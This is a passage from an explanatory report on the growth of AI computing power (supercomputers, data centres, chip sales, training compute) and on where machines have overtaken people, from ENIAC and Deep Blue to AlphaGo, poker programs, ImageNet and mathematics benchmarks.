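The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6 times a year, which together gives the overall factor of 2.5. These rates describe the ten fastest systems as a group. The top speed grew more slowly, by 1.9 times a year, or 58-fold in the just over six years from Summit to Colossus. Summit was far ahead of most other systems in 2019, so the rest of the top ten could grow faster by catching up. According to the paper, several large systems from 2017 and 2018 lie well above its trend line, and a trend that included them would probably show slower growth in the number of chips.

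The leading systems owned by companies became 2.7 times as fast each year, compared with 1.9 times for those owned by governments and universities. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. El Capitan, the fastest known public system for AI, had 22 percent of the theoretical peak speed of Colossus at 16-bit precision.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and probably captures government systems better than private ones, so its estimates of each company's share are unreliable. The growth rate of the largest systems is more reliable because very large installations are hard to hide. Still, Pilz and colleagues found only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs, so some leading machines could be missing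 too.

### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI now tracks large data centres through satellite images, building permits and company statements. If it knows which chips a site uses and how many, it adds up their power and speed. Otherwise it estimates the site's power, often from the visible cooling equipment, then works out how many chips that power could run.

Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, Epoch AI reported in June 2026. Colossus, now called Colossus 1, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached 300,000 in June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio had about 760,000 by May 2026. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data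 centers*. These two rates imply that computing power per watt at the record sites has risen by about 40 percent a year, a little faster than Pilz and colleagues found for the earlier period.

The evidence that growth accelerated from 2.5 to 3.3 times a year is weak. Pilz and colleagues studied the ten fastest systems at 16-bit precision, while the newer trend follows a single record at 8-bit precision and rests on about ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the size and opening date of each site within plausible limits, the fitted growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, which includes the older rate.

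At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed these five sites as the largest by computing power.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Operating power of the computing equipment | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 790 |
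| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 1,210 |

New Carlisle ranks second in electrical power but third in computing power because it runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips, which deliver less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's latest chips. The power column excludes cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 percent.

The figure of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2 is less certain than it looks. It comes from an overview that was online on 30 November, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, puts the site's operating power at 946 MW and therefore ranks New Carlisle first. Neither figure is the planned capacity, which is 1,531 MW and which SpaceXAI should reach in 2027. The most likely explanation is that only one of the two pages includes a recent expansion. In June, Epoch AI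 expected the site to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and the increase from that number to 1.475 million is almost exactly proportional to the increase from 946 to 1,246 MW. The two power figures differ by a factor of 1.3, which is within the normal error of such estimates, since Epoch AI expects only 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The largest planned site on the list is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which is scheduled to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Planned capacity is less certain than operating capacity because companies do not always keep to their schedules. In June, Epoch AI projected that Prometheus would have a million H100-equivalents by October, but the site had 770,000 at the end of November.

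No known data centre in China is comparable in size to Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's records now cover about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, much more than the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. But most of the recorded sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI could have missed a large one elsewhere.

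A large data centre isn't necessarily a single supercomputer. The owner may divide it among many customers and jobs, and its buildings may not have fast links between them. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes programming software.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Site records miss most of the world's chips, so Epoch AI also estimates the total from chip makers' sales. It has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. In January 2026 it reported that computing capacity was growing 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. In October it reported growth of 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months.

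Both rates describe the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, but over different periods. The January estimate came from fitting one trend to quarterly sales since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Its 90 percent confidence interval was 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, according to *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). In October, Epoch AI split the period and found that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s, and about 2.5 times a year since 2024. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 times averages roughly 3.3 times a year, so the two results agree, but the October result better describes current growth.

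Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Sales may also have dipped temporarily between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents between July and September, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

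Most of the increase has come from higher spending rather than better chips. Buyers spent about 3.8 billion dollars on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and 60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, according to the sales data behind the price trend. Spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold.

The cumulative total is less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. A later estimate for sales through 2025 is 20.2 million. Companies sold around 5 million in the last quarter of that year, so the January total probably left that quarter out. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old will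 make up about 60 percent of the stock, so the exact timing of when owners scrap old chips will have little effect on its size.

Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that the share held by the five largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Customs records suggest that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips. Pilz and colleagues used a completely different method and found 75 and 15 percent, which makes the American lead one of the firmer results in this field.

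H100-equivalents can understate growth in the work that the stock of AI chips can do, because they count only arithmetic. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also depend heavily on memory speed and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that, with these included, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How much the leading developers use

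The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them to develop AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they need, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for other businesses, such as cloud services. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025.

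| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five total about 6 million, less than a third of the chips sold by then. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first.

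OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so the company's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years while its electricity use grew less than tenfold. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and training and the rest to answer users' requests. In 2024, most of the computing power for research and training went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

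### How to calculate training compute

For language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate of the operations needed for training:

C = 6ND.

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its input by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The training program then compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affected the error. This takes about four operations per parameter, two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate how the parameter should change. Updating the parameters adds very little, because it happens only once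 per batch of many tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the details. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

the same as Meta's own figure. Training runs typically achieve about 40 percent of a chip's peak speed, the value that Pilz and colleagues also assume. At that rate, 16,000 H100s would sustain about 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and finish in roughly ten weeks.

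Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N in the rule should include only the active ones. The rule also leaves out the extra operations that very long texts require, and it covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and the training program rewards the successful ones. Writing each token of an attempt takes two operations per active parameter, but outsiders seldom know how many attempts there were.

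### The growth of training runs

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four to six times a year. Among the five largest models at any time, training compute has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The cost of training has risen more slowly, by 3.5 times a year. The figures are consistent, because they imply that compute per dollar grew about 1.4 times a year (5 ÷ 3.5), close to the yearly improvement in performance per dollar.

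Leading supercomputers become 2.5 or 3 times as fast each year, which is not enough by itself to support fivefold annual growth in training compute. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to longer training runs. They cite a slightly lower growth rate for training compute, 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024. The leading company systems became 3.0 times as fast each year, measured at whichever precision was fastest, and the largest training runs became 1.4 times as long, which multiplies to 4.2. Developers can't keep lengthening training runs indefinitely.

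Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A developer could therefore enlarge its next run by using more of the chips it already had, if it was willing to delay experiments or serve fewer customers.

### Estimates for individual models

Estimates for individual models are less certain than the trend, because most leading companies stopped publishing the size of their models and training data several years ago. OpenAI has never disclosed these details for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but the usual outside estimate is that training it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and calls this the largest known training run. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4 in a little over two years. It works out to growth of about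 four times a year, which is at the low end of the range for the overall trend.

Colossus 2, the largest data centre, would perform about 6 × 10^20 operations per second at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed. At that rate, it could repeat GPT-4's training run in less than ten hours and Grok 4's in about ten days, provided that all its chips could work together on one model.

Newer models do not always use more training compute than older ones. A September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had trained a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

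There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, so Grok 4 may rank first only because nobody outside the companies knows the size of later runs. The summary that ranks it first may also be out of date, since it still lists New Carlisle as the largest data centre. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. Colossus 2 could supply that in roughly twelve weeks, so a run of this size is physically possible, but no published evidence shows that any company has done one.

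## Where did fast calculation first take machines past people?

Machines overtook people at arithmetic in the 1940s, at checkers and chess in the 1990s, and at Go in 2016. Speed was enough for arithmetic, but the games also required a way to choose which of a huge number of possibilities to examine. Nobody knew how to do this well for Go, so the best Go players stayed ahead of machines for almost twenty years after the world chess champion lost to one.

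### Arithmetic

During the Second World War, the US Army employed people, many of them women, as "computers" to calculate firing tables, which told gunners how to aim at a given distance. According to Moye's *ENIAC* (1996), a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate the path of one shell with a 60-second flight time. A mechanical device called the differential analyzer took 15 minutes. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the Army and dedicated in 1946, took 30 seconds.

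The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours as the time a person needed to calculate one trajectory, and the American Physical Society gives up to 40. ENIAC was therefore between 1,400 and 4,800 times as fast as a person. A firing table contained at least 2,000 trajectories. At 20 hours each, they would have taken one person about twenty years. ENIAC could calculate them in 17 hours, not counting the time operators spent setting its switches and cables.

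Each trajectory involved about 750 multiplications, so a human computer completed roughly one multiplication every minute and a half, including the additions, copying and checking in between. An H100 chip running the Linpack benchmark is a few quadrillion (10^15) times as fast. It would be several hundred thousand times as fast as all eight billion people on Earth combined, if each had a desk calculator.

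### Weather forecasts

A late weather forecast is useless, so speed matters more in forecasting than in most calculations. In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for forecasting from the laws of physics. He divided the atmosphere into cells, calculated how the pressure, wind and temperature in each would change over a few hours, and used the results as the starting point for the next step. His one trial covered six hours on 20 May 1910 and took him about six weeks. It predicted that the pressure over central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of normal air pressure, but the pressure hardly changed. The error came mainly from small imbalances between wind and pressure in the starting data. When researchers later smoothed these out and repeated the calculation, the predicted change fell to less than one hectopascal.

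Richardson estimated that 64,000 human computers could just keep pace with the world's weather. Nobody ever assembled them.

In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC. Their equation was much simpler than Richardson's and described only the large-scale flow halfway up the atmosphere, on a grid of 270 points about 700 kilometres apart. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, including the handling of punched cards. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had started the project, estimated that the same work would have taken five years by hand (Lynch, 2008, *The ENIAC Forecasts*). Finishing it in a day would have required about 1,800 people who never waited for one another's results, and the forecast would still have arrived too late to use. Two years later, von Neumann's own computer needed only five minutes. Lynch's laptop ran the main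 part of the program in about 30 milliseconds, about three million times as fast as ENIAC.

The ENIAC forecasts were fast for their time but not very accurate. Lynch recreated all four and compared them with the assumption that the weather would not change. Measured by typical error, that assumption did about as well as the computer or better in three of the four cases. The computer did clearly better in three cases at predicting how pressure patterns varied from place to place, which matters more to a forecaster. Over the next few years, evidence grew that even this simple model could match conventional manual forecasts, and weather services began to use computer forecasts routinely in the mid-1950s.

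### Tree search and checkers

Games give a clearer comparison, because a person and a machine can play each other under the same rules.

| Game | Program | Year | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Chinook | 1994 | Marion Tinsley, world champion | Tinsley withdrew through illness after six draws |
| Chess | Deep Blue | 1997 | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5 |
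| Go | AlphaGo | 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| Poker, two players | Libratus | 2017 | Four leading specialists | Libratus won over 120,000 hands |
| Poker, six players | Pluribus | 2019 | Five professionals at a time | Pluribus won over 10,000 hands |

Programs for board games usually work by tree search. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each possible reply branches from that move. If a program could follow every branch to the end of the game, it could find perfect play by working backwards from the final results, assuming that each player always picks their best move. But a game with b legal moves per position and a length of d moves has about b^d possible sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess,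 which gives about 10^123 sequences. For Go, it puts b at about 250 and d at about 150, which gives about 10^360.

Programs therefore stop after a certain number of moves and apply an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side is ahead. They also save work with alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a piece. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because that one reply already makes the move worse than the first. At best, pruning reduces the number of positions from b^d to b^(d/2), so the program can look twice as far ahead in the same time.

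Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, combined alpha-beta search with a database of endgames. Its developers built the database backwards, starting with one-piece positions, then two-piece positions, and so on, and recorded whether each was a win, loss or draw. Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, narrowly beat Chinook in 1992. Their 1994 rematch didn't settle which was better because Tinsley fell ill, but by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player.

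*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but the proof did not have to cover them all. The team extended its database of solved endgames to all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until every line needed for the proof reached the database. This took around 10^14 further calculations. The result is a strategy that never loses from the start of the game, but not a solution for every possible position. Faster hardware helped a great deal. The eight-piece database took seven years to compute the first time, finishing in 1996, and one month in 2001.

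### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue relied on the same kind of search, with 480 custom chess chips. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that it averaged 126 million positions a second over the longer searches in the 1997 match, and that the often-quoted speed of 200 million was typical only of quiet positions. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at about two positions a second.

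At its average speed, Deep Blue could examine about 2.3 × 10^10 positions in three minutes. With 35 legal moves per position, that is enough to look between six and seven moves ahead without pruning, or about thirteen with perfect pruning, counting each player's moves separately. Its designers found that a three-minute search covered every line to an average depth of 12.2 moves and followed sequences of captures and threats much further.

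Deep Blue needed a better way of evaluating positions, as well as speed, to beat Kasparov. An earlier version searched 50 to 100 million positions a second in 1996 and lost to him 4–2. IBM more than doubled the number of chips for the rematch, but the team considered the search good enough and spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function. The final version recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as trapped pieces and the safety of the king. The team consulted a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to find its weaknesses.

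A one-point win over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, and IBM declined a further match, but later results removed the doubt. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) suggested that a faster chess chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 while running on ordinary PC processors at roughly a fifteenth of Deep Blue's speed.

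### Why Go took longer

Searching the same number of positions with perfect pruning, a program could look only eight or nine moves ahead in Go. Evaluating those positions was an even bigger problem. In chess, counting the pieces gives a useful estimate of who is ahead, with a queen worth nine pawns and a rook five. All Go stones have the same value, as ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol* explains, and a stone's usefulness depends on its relation to others across the board. Programmers never found a good formula for this, so searching faster only gave them more positions they couldn't judge.

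In 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur Go player, gave one of the best Go programs a handicap of 29 stones, which is like letting it make 29 free moves, and still won. Programs improved faster after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method judges a position by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end and counting how many each side wins, rather than by applying a formula. It spends more of its time on the moves that have done well. *Computer Go* (Müller, 2017) records that in 2008 a program running on a supercomputer with 3,200 processors beat a professional after receiving a nine-stone handicap. By 2015 the best programs needed a handicap of only three or four stones against top players.

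AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, added two kinds of neural network to this method. A policy network estimates which moves are promising, and a value network estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it correctly predicted their next move 57 percent of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself and becoming more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. DeepMind then trained the value network on positions from 30 million self-play games, each labelled with the game's winner.

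During a game, AlphaGo explores the tree repeatedly from the current position. At each step it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the lines that began with move a, P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that look natural, but the bonus u(a) shrinks with each visit, so the search keeps exploring a move only if it produces good results. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most often.

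In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Silver and colleagues say it examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. But running AlphaGo's neural networks takes several orders of magnitude more computation than a traditional evaluation, so examining fewer positions didn't mean using less computing power. This version ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017.

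### Self-play without human games

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules of Go. After playing about five million games against itself, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, according to Silver and colleagues' *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017).

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It has a single network, which gives each legal move a probability p and predicts the result v of the game. Tree search uses these outputs to look ahead, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

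(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that discourages extreme parameters. The first part is small when the network predicts the result accurately, and the second when its move probabilities match those from the search. The network thus learns to choose at a glance the moves that previously required a search, and the next search, guided by the improved network, is stronger again.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version won 28 games and drew 72 in a match of 100. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its training was short but used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games of self-play, so most of the computation happened before the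 match.

Critics objected that match conditions such as a fixed minute per move and little memory for stored positions handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind later ran 1,000 games under more normal conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

Superhuman programs can still have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games. He used a trick that another program had discovered, which made the Go program misjudge the safety of large encircled groups of stones.

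### Chess ratings

Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network and still searches very quickly. It has a rating of around 3,650 on the list kept by CCRL, a group of hobbyists who test chess programs. The highest official rating any person has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. Both lists use the Elo system, in which a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

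1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 768 points implies that Stockfish would score almost 99 points in 100 games against Carlsen at his peak.

That calculation is unreliable because the two scales have no common zero. Elo ratings depend only on results within a group of players, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. People earn official ratings by playing people, while CCRL's programs play each other, on standard hardware and at different time limits. The top programs also draw most of their games when they start from balanced positions, which pushes their ratings closer together. Matches with handicaps are better evidence of a large gap. In 2016 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2.5–1.5, although it started each game at a disadvantage, such as a missing pawn.

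### Poker

Chess and Go players see the whole board, but poker players hide their cards, so the value of a position in poker depends on what each player believes about the other's hand. Betting only with good cards reveals when a player has them, so a strong player must also bluff, unpredictably but at the right rate.

Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, learned such a strategy through a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimization. After each simulated hand, the program calculates how much more it would have won with each alternative action. It adds up these "regrets" over many hands and chooses actions with large positive totals more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about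 10^161 decision points, so Libratus first solved a simplified version of the game, then calculated a more detailed strategy for each situation as it arose.

Over 120,000 hands in January 2017, the poker program Libratus won an average of 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, a margin that luck could hardly explain. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed with Facebook, won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands at six-player tables, with a standard error of 2.5, so the evidence for its superiority is weaker. An equilibrium strategy is also not guaranteed to win against several opponents. Libratus used millions of processor-core hours on a supercomputer, while Pluribus needed eight days of training on one 64-core server, mainly because its developers found a way to search only a few moves ahead.

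### Recognising photographs

People recognise objects without conscious calculation, but neural networks do it with ordinary arithmetic. Fast chips made networks of a useful size practical. The standard test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph and was marked wrong only if the correct one was not among them. The best error rate fell from about 26 percent in 2011 to 15 percent in 2012, when a team from Toronto trained a network on two GPUs. Microsoft reported 4.94 percent in February 2015, and in December it reported 3.57 percent with a group of networks that included ResNet-152.

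News reports compared these results with a human error rate of 5.1 percent. That figure came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a Stanford doctoral student, who labelled 1,500 images after practising on 500. A second person labelled 258 images and got 12 percent wrong. With 1,500 images, Karpathy's score has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points from chance alone, so Microsoft's first result could not be distinguished from his, but its December result could.

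The test also favoured machines. More than a hundred of the categories were dog breeds, and a network can learn each breed from over a thousand examples. Karpathy made about a quarter of his mistakes because he didn't realise the right category existed. Many photographs showed several objects, but only one label counted as correct. In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people, counting every correct label as right, and found that only the newest networks matched the best of the five. On new, similar photographs, the people did as well as before, but every network was less accurate.

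## In which tasks of knowledge and reasoning do AI systems now outperform people?

AI systems now do better than the best people in programming contests, on very hard mathematics problems with a definite answer, and at changing strangers' opinions in text chats. They beat typical experts at graduate-level science questions and at many short pieces of professional work. In abstract puzzles and in forecasting world events, the evidence shows only that they beat ordinary people. These findings depend on who took the tests and under what conditions, and both vary a great deal.

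### What a fair comparison needs

Most AI tests have no human score for comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduced tests for language models, counted 146 with a human baseline and 305 without one. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. Kevin Wei and colleagues argued at a machine-learning conference in 2025 that existing baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons with AI. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, which cites their work, places people and AI models on one scale of ability. It was also limited by the available baselines, and found only two to four scores for most groups of people.

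Some human baselines come from a single person, such as the first human error rate for ImageNet. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, one computer science doctoral student scored 40 percent and one three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent. Whether a model that scores 60 percent outperforms people therefore depends on which of the two is used as the baseline.

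*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what share of them the machine outperforms. This method suits claims about people in general, but claims about experts need a sample of experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, how those people were recruited, and how their test conditions differed from the machine's.

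For a fair comparison, people also need enough time, a reason to try hard, and the same tools as the machine. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business tasks, gave its two human participants a soft limit of four hours and let them use Claude Opus 4.8 as an assistant. Its human scores therefore measure people working with AI and are weak evidence of what people can do alone.

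A model may also have learned a test's answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Most leading models show signs of it on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest whose problems are online. Testing models on new or secret questions largely avoids contamination.

Finally, a best attempt is a different measure from an average one. If a solver has a probability p of solving a problem and makes k independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

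1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 57 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, but repetition still raises the success rate considerably. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 46 percent of a set of mathematics problems at least once in 32 runs, and only one of the problems it solved had no earlier recorded solution by an AI.

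Here, a system counts as above the best people if it beats champions or leading specialists. It counts as above typical experts if it beats trained people in the field but nobody has shown that it beats the best of them. It counts as above ordinary people if its only demonstrated lead is over members of the public.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath consists of original problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 is the most difficult part of the benchmark.

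| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best model at launch | about 5% | original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The last score, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists among the model's results, corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

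In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed 12, so 42 percent of the original problems had errors. In Tier 4, 19 of 50 did. Some of the jump in scores after March may therefore come from the corrections, since a faulty answer key can mark a correct solution wrong. But progress also continued on the corrected set, where OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0 percent.

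Contamination is a greater concern than usual with FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has seen part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those and 55 percent of the 20 that OpenAI did not have. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, although the gap could be due to chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were ones OpenAI had never seen. GPT-6 Astra failed on only one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of the unseen ones.

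Human performance on the FrontierMath benchmark has been measured only roughly. In 2025 about forty strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, spent four and a half hours on 23 problems from the easier tiers. They could use the internet but not AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team scored 19 percent and that 35 percent of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22 percent in a single attempt. The 19 percent figure understates human ability because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, while the 35 percent figure overstates it because each problem could be attempted by up to eight teams. Epoch AI's best guess for the human score on the easier tiers as a whole was 30 to 50 percent, and it noted that people would probably do better with more time.

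No group of people has taken Tier 4 under similar conditions. The people who wrote the problems could solve them together, since each knows the answer to their own. But Tier 4 covers so many fields that no single mathematician, and probably no small team, could solve 40 of 41 problems in a few days.

Contests for people provide a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recounts that official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. They gave a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI claimed the same score for its system, but it had chosen the three former medallists who marked the proofs. Both systems solved five of the six problems. About a tenth of the students won gold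 and five had perfect scores, so the best students were still ahead in July 2025.

AI has since solved some problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems. It said that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of them in at least ten years. Each solution cost less than 2,000 dollars, but Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. A month later the company reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

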